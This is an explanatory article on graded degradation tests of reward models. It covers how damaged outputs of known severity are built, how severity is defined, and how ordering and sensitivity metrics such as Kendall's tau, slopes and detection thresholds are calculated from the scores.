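# Testing reward models with outputs of graded quality

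## What is a graded degradation test of a reward model?

A reward model is a learned model that reads a prompt and an AI system's output, then scores the output. The score is meant to reflect how good the output is, or how much people would prefer it. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every output produced during training. A graded degradation test checks whether the scores follow quality. The tester takes a good output, makes several versions that are worse by known amounts, and checks whether the score falls with each drop in quality.

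### Where the scores come from

The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the output into a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to train one. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training then adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

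P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. For each pair in the data, training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, with the chosen answer in the place of A. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin.

Most training sets don't record how much better the chosen answer was. Annotators sometimes rate answers on a scale, but developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the loss that encouraged a wider margin between scores when the preference was stronger, but Lambert reports that the team left it out of Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. A reward model therefore learns the size of a gap only indirectly, from how consistently people chose one kind of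 answer over another. This training doesn't guarantee that twice the damage to an answer lowers its score by twice as much, or even that more damage lowers it more.

The scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model in training (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In best-of-N sampling, the language model does not change. It writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate use, in which developers keep the top-scoring answers as data for further training.

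Three other kinds of model do a similar job to the standard reward model. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the finished answer. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two, and some developers use its verdicts as the reward in training. A rubric grader is an LLM judge that checks an answer against a written list of criteria and adds up the points; *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) studies rewards of this type. None of the three has to use the Bradley–Terry formula, but a tester can still damage an output and watch how the score changes.

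### The test

Call the undamaged answer the clean output. From it the tester makes damaged versions, each with a stated severity level, such as the number of false claims or the share of reasoning steps removed. The clean output and its damaged versions together form a graded series. If y₀ is the clean output and y₁ to y_K are the versions in order of severity, the reward model orders the series correctly when

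r(y₀) > r(y₁) > … > r(y_K)

Suppose the prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and the clean answer makes ten true statements. The tester writes versions with one, three and six of those statements made false, keeping length, tone and layout the same. Ideally, the scores fall as the errors increase, for example from 4.0 to 3.1, 1.8 and 0.2. If the scores are instead 4.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the reward model passes a test that only compares the clean answer with each damaged one, but it fails to score the answer with six false statements below the answer with three.

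The severity of the damage is "known" only in the sense that someone assigned it using a written rule. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of damaged medical reasoning, computes a severity score from the share of steps affected (weight 0.35), how critical the damaged step is for safety (0.35) and the type of error (0.30). It warns that its severity levels describe how the examples were built, and that no physicians independently rated the harm. If a reward model's scores don't follow the order set by such a rule, the fault may lie with either the model or the rule.

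Researchers used planted errors of this kind in 2022 to stress-test automatic metrics for generated text. But Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to rejected answers made by perturbing the chosen one, because forced errors may not resemble the errors a reward model encounters in training.

### Bad against worse

Ordinary benchmarks do not test whether a reward model ranks a full set of answers in the correct order. RewardBench, the most widely used, measures how often the model gives the preferred answer in a pair the higher score, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes. RM-Bench is closer to a degradation test because it contains deliberately injected errors, but its result is still an accuracy score. Most subsets of RewardBench 2 put one correct answer among three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. The result still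 depends only on whether the correct answer scores highest, so the order of the incorrect answers has no effect.

That order can matter a good deal in training. Policy-gradient algorithms, which are usually used for this work, raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. On a hard prompt, every answer the policy writes may be flawed. If four sampled answers contain one, two, four and six false claims, the policy can learn only from the differences between these bad answers. A reward model that gives all four the same score provides no training signal here, even if it would reliably score a flawless answer higher.

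The spacing of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a policy is likely to write. They prove that the training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the lower bound. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, training can be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a much less accurate one, at least in their simplified setting. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory.

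Training does not need the reward model to get the whole order right, however. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an output which scores below the policy's starting average will generally not gain probability, so a mistake about how far below it belongs is mostly harmless. For the cricket answers, confusing four false claims with six does little harm once the policy usually makes one. The same confusion does more harm at the start of training, or on hard prompts, where an answer with four false claims may be better than average. The paper also proves that some errors help, because too low a score for a mediocre but probable answer can stop the policy from settling on it. The proofs concern simplified policies and a single prompt, but they are reason enough not to treat every misordered pair in a graded series as equally serious.

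Results on real benchmarks suggest that pairwise accuracy hides such differences. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports three measures for reward models that score answers about video: pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy, and Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward have similar pairwise accuracies, 68.4% and 67.0%, but their best-of-N accuracies are 44.8% and 36.6%, and their tau values are 0.496 and 0.352. Skywork-VL-Reward's pairwise accuracy is six points higher than R1-Reward's, but its tau is almost the same, at 0.499. The models scored natural answers rather than graded series, so these results do not show how they would respond to planted errors.

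### Why raw drops cannot be compared

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added constant can differ between prompts. A reward model could score all its answers to medical questions around 8 and all its poems around −2, and fit the training data exactly as well as one that centred both on zero. A score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and it also means nothing if a damaged medical answer outscores a clean poem. The tester has to subtract scores within each series, r(y₀) − r(y_k), which cancels the constant, before averaging over prompts.

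This restriction comes from how people collect the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt, and that comparing answers to different prompts can improve the annotations. Training on such comparisons would give a reward model some basis for scoring answers to different prompts on a common scale, which standard training does not provide.

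Subtracting scores removes the offset, but the size of the drop still depends on each model's scale. A drop of 2 points from one reward model and 0.5 from another, for the same three false claims, does not show that the first is more sensitive. In theory, one point multiplies the odds of being preferred by e, about 2.7. But these odds are for the annotators behind one particular training set, and a model trained on people who often disagreed will have smaller margins than one trained on people who rarely did. An LLM judge that marks out of ten uses a different scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every drop ten times as large without changing any ranking, so Razin and colleagues normalise the scores before they compare variances.

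### Harmless edits and corrupted labels

An invariance test also edits outputs, but the edits leave quality unchanged, so the score should not change. Malik and colleagues describe ReWordBench as checking whether reward models are robust to typos and paraphrases, which change the surface of a text. Both kinds of test are needed because a reward model that penalized every departure from the original wording would do very well on graded series but fail an invariance test by lowering the score of a correct answer that had been paraphrased.

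The "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2 combines both demands in one score. Its questions have many right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it also earns credit when the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. That spread also helps interpret score drops in a graded series. A half-point drop after a planted error means little if swapping "red" for "green" changes the score by as much.

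Label corruption is less similar to a graded degradation test, though the two are easy to confuse because label corruption is also described in terms of doses and responses. The experimenter damages the preference data used to train the reward model, then tests the resulting model on intact outputs. This measures how much bad data the training can tolerate, not whether a finished reward model can detect a false claim. Graded damage can also be applied elsewhere. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* corrupts a judge's verdicts on the criteria, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) corrupts the rubrics themselves at three levels.

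*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is the clearest recent example. It starts from "choice blindness", people's tendency not to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and, on some trials, then showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu trained models on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 preference pairs, after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs. The figures below are for the smaller of two architectures (86 million parameters), over five training runs. The effect size is the average change in reward margin divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

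| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy (points) | Effect size of the change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.45 |

When a tenth of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, which few developers would notice, but the margin shrank measurably. Wu's fitted curve shows the smaller model's margin halving when 16.3% of the labels are wrong, and the margin of the larger model, which has 2 billion parameters, halving at 32.6%. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact.

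Wu's claim that accuracy remains "virtually unchanged" while the signal halves is a little strong. With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels are pure noise and accuracy falls to chance, a drop of 17.4 points. At 30%, the model had already lost 4.5 points, about a quarter of that. Still, the margin shrank earlier and by more than accuracy did. In a best-of-N trial on 200 prompts, the gain from choosing among up to 64 answers fell from 0.335 points with clean labels to about zero with half the labels swapped. Wu measured this gain with the clean reward model's own score and did not train a policy on any of the corrupted models.

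## How is an output made worse by a known amount?

To build a graded series, testers have to know how the outputs rank in quality before any reward model scores them. They edit a good output by a fixed rule, ask a language model to add errors to it, or collect outputs from a weaker model. A fixed rule gives the most control over the edit, while a weaker model gives the most natural errors but almost no control over any single output.

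### Edits by rule

A script can delete every third sentence, shuffle the steps of a recipe or replace each year with a different one. (For images, the equivalent is a blur of fixed strength.) The tester knows exactly which characters changed and can repeat the edit on thousands of outputs at almost no cost. But the script doesn't account for meaning, so it doesn't control how much worse the output gets. Deleting a sentence that repeats an earlier one may improve an answer, and the same shuffle that ruins a recipe's steps does no harm to its ingredient list.

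*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) tests metrics that measure whether a summary is faithful to its source. It does this by automatically inserting up to one, two or three factual errors into reference summaries, with errors about named entities kept separate from other errors. Some summaries at the three-error level may contain fewer than three, because a one-sentence news summary may not have room for them all.

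Their results also show that the size of an edit is a poor measure of the damage it does. Swapping "increased" for "decreased" in a sentence about Scotland's renewable energy output reverses its meaning but doesn't change its score on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the average ROUGE-L score even rose from 9.42 to 9.55 as the maximum number of non-entity errors went from one to three.

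### Errors written by a language model

A language model can choose an edit that makes a particular claim false, which a script can't do reliably. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions for 22 kinds of error, including wrong units, wrong formulas, misspellings and missing facts, and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite good answers to contain them. The model sometimes introduced a different error, introduced the error in the wrong style, or explained an error that it had left out of the answer. Reviewers therefore compared every rewritten answer with the original and marked it as valid, invalid or "score invariant", meaning the change deserved no penalty. The final set has 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with harmless edits.

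This method controls the kind of error but not the amount of damage. The instructions don't specify whether a wrong formula should lower an answer's score more than a misspelling, so the set can test only whether a score moves in the right direction. Doddapaneni and colleagues argue that the clean answers need not be perfect for this purpose, and they checked only a quarter of them by hand. A graded series needs more careful checking, because if the clean answer already has an unnoticed error, the version with "one false claim" has two, and if the planted error replaces the old one, the total doesn't rise.

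Narrower instructions reduce the side effects. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) had GPT-4o put an inaccuracy into every sentence of a summary by replacing specific words rather than writing new sentences. Word-overlap metrics would have penalised new sentences for their wording as well as their errors, making the comparison unfair. Reward models can also respond to wording, so the same precaution makes sense when testing them.

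### Outputs from weaker models

The tester can also use unedited outputs from a smaller model, an earlier version, or a compressed copy of the same model. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The errors in these outputs occur naturally, but the weaker model's outputs are worse only on average. *K-SORT EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the image generator FLUX.1-dev at 28.83 and two 4-bit versions of it at 27.93 and 27.66. These scores summarise results over many prompts, and for a given prompt the compressed model may well have drawn the better picture.

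Research on compressed language models suggests that such reversals are common. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compression turned some right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many outputs don't change at all. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) report in *BEFORE THE FLIP* that 4-bit quantization changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, about 3%, from models that answer questions about images. A tester who labelled all 9,000 as worse would be wrong about nearly all of them.

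The damage is also uneven. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that the loss from quantization fell mostly on items where the full model already had low confidence. The average difference can be clearer for longer, free-form answers. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks. Even there, a tester who wants to know how the outputs for each prompt rank in quality has to get people to grade them, so the compression adds little beyond a supply of flawed answers.

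### Four meanings of severity

When testers state an amount of damage, they may mean the number of errors, the share of the output that changed, the distance of each error from the truth, or the harm it would do to someone who relied on it. These can disagree about the same outputs. Suppose that a 100-word answer describes a made-up medicine, and a tester damages it in four ways:

| Damaged version (invented) | False claims | Words changed | Largest error in a figure | Likely harm |
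|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minor figures each off by 2% | 3 | 3 | 2% | None |
| One sentence reworded throughout, with one minor figure off by 2% | 1 | 20 | 2% | None |
| "Sold in 15 countries" becomes "sold in 150 countries" | 1 | 1 | 900% | None |
| Daily limit of 4 tablets becomes 6 | 1 | 1 | 50% | Overdose |

Each of the four versions is the worst by one measure. A reward model that gave its lowest score to the version with the wrong daily limit would fail a test based on the number of errors, although most people would agree with that score.

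The share of changed words is the easiest of these to compute but the least informative about quality. Counting false claims is more meaningful if the claims are similarly important. Distance from the truth works for dates and quantities, but there is no obvious way to compare wrong names by it. Developers often care most about harm, which depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. A formula can combine several of these measures, as MedPRMBench's does by adding the share of damaged steps to a safety rating, but whoever uses it must also justify the weights.

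### How people rate errors of equal size

People can see large differences in quality between outputs even when the number of errors and the size of the edit are fixed. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested this with Chinese descriptions of photographs. The annotators who wrote the descriptions changed a single character in each one to introduce an error in the person's age, the person's gender, the type of clothing or its colour. For example, a yellow shirt might become purple, or a man might become a boy. Raters saw each faulty description beside either the photograph or a correct description. Eight images, four errors and these two conditions gave 64 stimuli.

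Twenty-five university students and several LLMs rated the quality of each faulty description from 0 to 100. The table gives the estimates for the condition with photographs, from a statistical model that accounts for repeated ratings. The first row is the estimated rating for an age error. The other rows are differences from it, so a negative number means that the raters considered the error worse than an age error.

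| Error | Humans | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (rating out of 100) | 52.8 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Clothing type | +0.6 | +12.9 | −4.6 |
| Clothing colour | −20.1 | +2.1 | −10.4 |
| Gender | −27.6 | −9.2 | −13.8 |

A one-character edit could therefore leave a description with a rating of about 53 or about 25, depending on which character changed. Like the students, GPT-4o rated gender errors as the worst, but it rated colour errors about as leniently as age errors, whereas the students' ratings for those two differed by 20 points. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, ranked the errors more like the students did, but with smaller gaps between the ratings.

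If a tester had asked GPT-4o to assign the severity levels, a reward model that scored colour errors far below age errors would have looked faulty even though it agreed with people. In the text-only condition, DeepSeek-V3's scores had the highest correlation with the human ratings of any model, at 0.78. But scores that correlate well overall can still be consistently wrong about one kind of error, and a graded series made from that kind of error would then have the wrong severity levels.

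Human ratings of severity also vary between studies. In a similar study from 2020 by van Miltenburg and colleagues, raters judged colour errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. In the newer study the order was gender, colour, age and clothing type, although the difference between the last two was negligible when raters could see the photograph. Sun and colleagues suggest that the order changed because they tested people in a laboratory instead of online and didn't show them the correct description alongside the photograph. The sample was also small and narrow, with eight images and raters whose average age was 23. Testers who want to base severity on human judgement should collect ratings for the kind of output they are testing, from the kind of reader it is meant for.

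### A nine-level scale

Written definitions can make such ratings more consistent. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, built a scale for grading factual errors that language models make on their own. It runs from 0 to 4 in steps of a half:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Correct and complete |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision that would not mislead a careful reader |
| 1.0 | Wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, such as a wrong middle name |
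| 1.5 | Wrong claim that could lead a reader to a modestly wrong conclusion |
| 2.0 | Clearly wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on, such as the wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5 | Several wrong claims, or one that is central to the question |
| 3.0 | Answer built around a wrong central claim |
| 3.5 | Invented information, stated confidently but confined to one part of the answer |
| 4.0 | Invention of a large part of the answer, such as a court case that never happened |

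The scale combines several meanings of severity. Some of the lower levels are separated by distance from the truth, the middle levels depend on the number and importance of the false claims, and the top two depend on whether the model made something up. Three human experts used the scale on 519 answers. Their agreement, measured by a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. LLM judges agreed less, with 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. Wang also had an expert check 340 answers that the LLM judges placed at 2.0. The expert would have given 0.0 or 0.5 to a third of them, including correct answers that came with caveats or rounded a number differently.

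Nine levels may be more than raters can use. In a pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six, and the rater seldom chose the half-point levels. Yet when the levels were merged into seven or five, the paper's ranking of models by their severity profiles barely resembled the original, which suggests that the ranking depends partly on distinctions that people can't make reliably. The whole-number levels are a safer choice for a graded series.

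The kind of error also changes as the level rises. Among answers at levels 0.5 to 1.0, 71% of the errors were failures to recall the right fact and none were fabrications. At levels 2.0 to 4.0, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. If a reward model's score drops from level 1 to level 4, the model may be responding specifically to fabrication rather than to severity. To tell which, the tester needs some series in which the errors grow more severe but stay the same kind.

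### What else the edit changes

Planting an error usually changes more than the truth of a claim. Removing a fact makes the answer shorter, and adding a false sentence makes it longer. A careless word swap can break the grammar, so that the score falls because the sentence reads badly. An LLM that rewrites an answer tends to tidy the wording as well, which can raise the damaged version's score and hide part of the drop the error causes.

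Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a correction for this. Their method estimates how much a reward model's score depends on some attribute of a response, such as positive sentiment. The simplest approach would be to have an LLM rewrite a response without the attribute, and compare the scores of the original and the rewrite. But that comparison also includes every other change the LLM made. RATE rewrites twice instead:

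1. Take a response y that has the attribute, and ask an LLM to remove the attribute and change nothing else. Call the result y′.
2. Ask the same LLM to put the attribute back into y′, again changing nothing else. Call the result y″.
3. Subtract the scores of the two rewrites, r(y″) − r(y′). The original does not enter the calculation.
4. For responses that lack the attribute, add it first and then remove it. The difference is then r(y′) − r(y″), so that the version with the attribute always comes first.
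5. Average the differences over many responses.

Both y′ and y″ have passed through the LLM, so both carry its usual traces, and subtracting one score from the other tends to cancel them. To test this, Reber and colleagues measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward. The effect should be zero, but they added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2 points if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but zero, the correct value, if the two rewrites are compared. Over the whole set, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as typos became more frequent, while RATE's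 estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the LLM's unintended changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and that those changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

For a degradation test, the attribute would be a false claim. An LLM inserts the error and then corrects it, and the tester compares the damaged version with the corrected one instead of the clean output. This goes beyond the paper's experiments, and the assumption about direction seems less likely to hold here, since an LLM may add an explanation or a caveat when correcting a mistake but not when inserting one. The tester should also check that the corrected version contains the right fact. Because RATE works by averaging, it can correct the mean drop at a severity level but not an individual series.

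### Checks and a worked series

Whichever method the tester uses, someone has to confirm that each planted error is there. Reviewers had to check every answer GPT-4-Turbo rewrote. Rule-based edits need the same check, because they may change a number that doesn't matter. The tester should then compare the original and edited texts word by word to confirm that nothing else changed, and check that the new false claim doesn't contradict another sentence. A contradiction would let a reward model detect the error without using factual knowledge.

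Finally, the invariance test needs a harmless counterpart to each damaged version, made with an edit of the same size that leaves every claim true. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) compared how metrics' scores changed after factual corrections to summaries and after rewrites that kept the facts. Only one metric, an LLM judge based on ChatGPT, consistently distinguished the two.

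The following series, invented for illustration, meets these requirements. The prompt is a request for a short account of Apollo 11, and the clean answer has five claims in 33 words: "Apollo 11 launched in July 1969. It carried three astronauts. Armstrong stepped onto the Moon first. The lander touched down in the Sea of Tranquility. The crew splashed down in the Pacific Ocean."

| False claims | Change added at this level | Harmless change in the control version | Words |
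|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 33 |
| 1 | "Pacific" becomes "Atlantic" | "crew" becomes "astronauts" | 33 |
| 2 | "Tranquility" becomes "Serenity" | "lander" becomes "module" | 33 |
| 3 | "three" becomes "four" | "carried" becomes "transported" | 33 |
| 4 | "Armstrong" becomes "Aldrin" | "stepped" becomes "walked" | 33 |

Each version keeps the earlier changes and adds one more. This nesting makes the order hard to dispute, because the order stays the same however much weight a reader gives to each claim. Without nesting, the version with one false claim might name the wrong man as first on the Moon, while the version with two gets only the ocean and the landing site wrong. A reasonable judge could then prefer the version with two.

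Nesting the errors determines which outputs are worse, but not by how much. Most readers would probably consider the wrong astronaut a worse mistake than the wrong ocean, so a good reward model's score should drop more at the last level than at the first. If every series in a test made its most important claim false last, average scores would seem to fall faster as errors accumulated, regardless of how the number of errors affected them. The tester can avoid this by making several series from the same answer and changing the order in which the claims become false.

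## How is sensitivity calculated from the scores?

Suppose that two invented reward models, A and B, score the Apollo 11 series, from the clean answer to the version with four false claims:

| False claims | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Score from B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Which model is more sensitive depends on the measure. Model A's score falls by half a point with each error, while model B's score falls by 1.5 points at the first error and then fluctuates between 0.3 and 0.6.

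### Order

The simplest measure is accuracy at a given severity level k, which compares the clean output with one damaged version:

accuracy(k) = share of series in which r(y₀) > r(y_k)

Both models score the clean answer higher at every level, so both have 100% accuracy. The Bradley–Terry formula also uses the size of the gap. It converts B's first drop of 1.5 points into a probability of 0.82 that a judge prefers the clean answer, and A's drop of 0.5 into 0.62. A tester who tested only answers with one error would conclude that B is the better model.

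To test the order of the damaged versions, the tester can count the steps at which the score moves the right way. With K damaged versions,

adjacent order = (number of k from 1 to K with r(y_{k−1}) > r(y_k)) / K

A gets all four steps right and B gets three, because B's score rises between the second and third errors. This measure doesn't reflect how far out of place a version is. Scores of 1.0, 0.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6 also get three of the four steps right, even though the three worst versions all outscore the clean answer.

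Kendall's tau avoids this by comparing every version with every other. If C pairs are in the right order and D are in the wrong order, among n versions,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five versions make ten pairs. A orders all ten correctly, so its tau is 1.0. B has seven right and three wrong, which gives 0.4, and the series with 1.8 in the middle gets −0.2. But four of B's seven correct pairs include the clean output. Among the four damaged versions alone, B has three pairs right and three wrong, a tau of zero. The tester can see most clearly that B has saturated after the first error by recalculating tau without the clean output.

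Tau has several versions, which differ in how they treat ties. LLM judges that give whole-number marks produce many ties. If a judge marks a series 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, four pairs are right and six are tied. The formula above gives 0.4. Tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties, gives 0.63, and a version that drops tied pairs gives 1.0. The plain formula is the right one here because each output in a graded series has a different severity, so every tie is a failure to tell two levels apart. It also converts easily into a percentage. *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance* (2026), which tests quality measures for Raman spectroscopy, counts each tie as half right, which makes the share of correct pairs (1 + τ)/2. That share is 70% for both this judge and B.

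If the set includes harmless edits or several versions with the same severity, some pairs should be scored as ties. *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that existing versions of tau give no credit for correctly predicted ties. In its example, one metric misranks 1 pair of 15 and another misranks 6, yet the first metric's tau is about the same as the second's or lower.

In practice, a metric that is better at separating clean from damaged outputs can be worse at ordering the damaged ones by severity. *dipIQ* (2019) compared image-quality metrics on 4,744 photographs and 94,880 copies damaged by compression, noise or blur. The metric QAC separated clean from damaged images slightly better than NIQE did (0.923 against 0.911, where 1 is perfect), but its average rank correlation with severity was lower (0.870 against 0.989). T2IScoreScore, a later benchmark for image generation, also reports separate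 scores for ordering and separation.

### Size of the drop

Tau treats a drop of 0.01 and a drop of 5 alike. The slope of a straight line fitted to the scores measures how much the score changes for each extra unit of severity:

slope = Σ (k − k̄) r(y_k) / Σ (k − k̄)²

where k̄ is the average severity level. For A the slope is −0.50 points per error, and for B it is −0.31. Fitted to the four damaged versions alone, B's slope is exactly zero, so the whole −0.31 comes from the first drop.

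A slope can't show the shape of the decline. With five evenly spaced levels, the middle one has zero weight in the formula, so B's score for two errors could be 0.3 or 3.0 without changing the slope. Calculating a slope also counts each false claim as equally damaging.

To compare reward models with different scales, the tester can divide each drop by the ordinary spread of scores for that prompt:

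standardised drop(k) = (r(y₀) − r(y_k)) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's scores for unedited answers to the same prompt. If s is 0.4 for A and 1.5 for B, the first error lowers A's score by 1.25 standard deviations and B's by 1.0, so B's apparent lead at one error disappears. Four errors lower A's score by 5.0 standard deviations and B's by 1.07.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses a similar statistic, Cohen's d, to compare metrics that score peer reviews. Deleting every other sentence from reviews of 300 papers lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap, by 0.28 standard deviations. The drop disappeared when GPT-4o filled the gaps with sentences in the same style, which suggests that it was largely due to length. That study calculates the standard deviation across reviews of all 300 papers. A reward model's offset can differ between prompts,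 so s has to be calculated from answers to one prompt.

Some training algorithms divide by a similar spread. One of them is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and, as *MatrixReward* (2026) sets out, gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s_r + ε)

where r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable. If a policy happened to write the four damaged Apollo answers, the two reward models would produce these advantages:

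| False claims | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from A | +1.16 | +0.39 | −0.39 | −1.16 |
| Advantage from B | +0.39 | −1.16 | +1.16 | −0.39 |

B's scores for these answers differ by at most 0.3 points, but the division stretches them to the same range as A's. The answer with three false claims gets the strongest push upwards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes how this division by the spread magnifies noise in the reward when the noise is large relative to the differences in true quality. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the trained model's answers.

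The standardised drop has a related weakness, because a large s may reflect real differences in quality among the ordinary answers or just noise. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all ordinary answers, s will be very small, and even a slight response to a planted error will produce a large standardised drop.

### Detection thresholds and false alarms

A tester may want to know how bad an answer has to be before the reward model reliably notices. Researchers on human perception answer the equivalent question with a psychometric function, which relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of detecting it. In the form that *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives for image distortions,

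Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ) f(x)

where x is the severity, f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and γ is the success rate from guessing. The threshold is the severity at which Ψ reaches a chosen value. In a comparison of two outputs γ is 50%, so 75% is a natural choice, halfway between guessing and perfection. If a reward model preferred the clean answer in 58%, 71%, 84% and 93% of series at one to four errors, its threshold would be three errors, or about 2.3 if the tester interpolates between levels.

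Thresholds differ greatly between types of damage. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measured the weakest distortion that people and AI models could perceive in images, on scales of up to 50 levels for most distortions. People noticed blur at level 1.2 on average, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images and text, noticed it at 2.9. The thresholds for noise were 2.2 for people and 12.8 for the model. A single threshold for all damage would hide such differences. A threshold also doesn't show how scores change beyond it. For example, B has the best possible threshold, one error, but can't distinguish one error from four.

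The guess rate of 50% assumes that an edit has no effect unless it causes harm. To check this, the tester measures a false-alarm rate on the harmless control versions:

false alarms(ε) = share of harmless edits with |r(y₀) − r(y₀′)| > ε

Here y₀′ is the clean output after a harmless edit, and ε is the largest difference at which the tester still treats two scores as equal. The detection rate has to use the same tolerance and count a drop only if it exceeds ε. Otherwise the tester could choose a strict rule for one rate and a lenient rule for the other.

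Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, show how the tolerance trades one rate against the other. In their simplest case, quality comes in whole steps, and random noise shifts each score by up to half a step either way. Measuring ε in steps, they prove that for outputs one step apart

detection rate = 1 − ε²/2

false-alarm rate = (1 − ε)²

With no tolerance (ε = 0), the reward model ranks every better output above every worse one, but it also gives different scores to every pair of equally good outputs, and each such pair is a false alarm. Raising ε to two-thirds of a step reduces false alarms to 11% and detection to 78%. This gives the highest average of the detection rate and the share of equally good pairs without a false alarm.

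Viswanathan and colleagues then tested four widely used reward models on the "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2, treating all right answers to a question as equally good. With scores normalised within each prompt and a tolerance of 0.10, the models ranked right answers above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave different scores to 55% to 65% of the pairs that should have tied. When the question asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one version of Skywork gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8. Some readers may well prefer the more famous winner, but the researchers regard that as a matter of taste, not quality. The false-alarm rate on control edits could be much lower, because a control edit changes only the wording, whereas these answers are different names.

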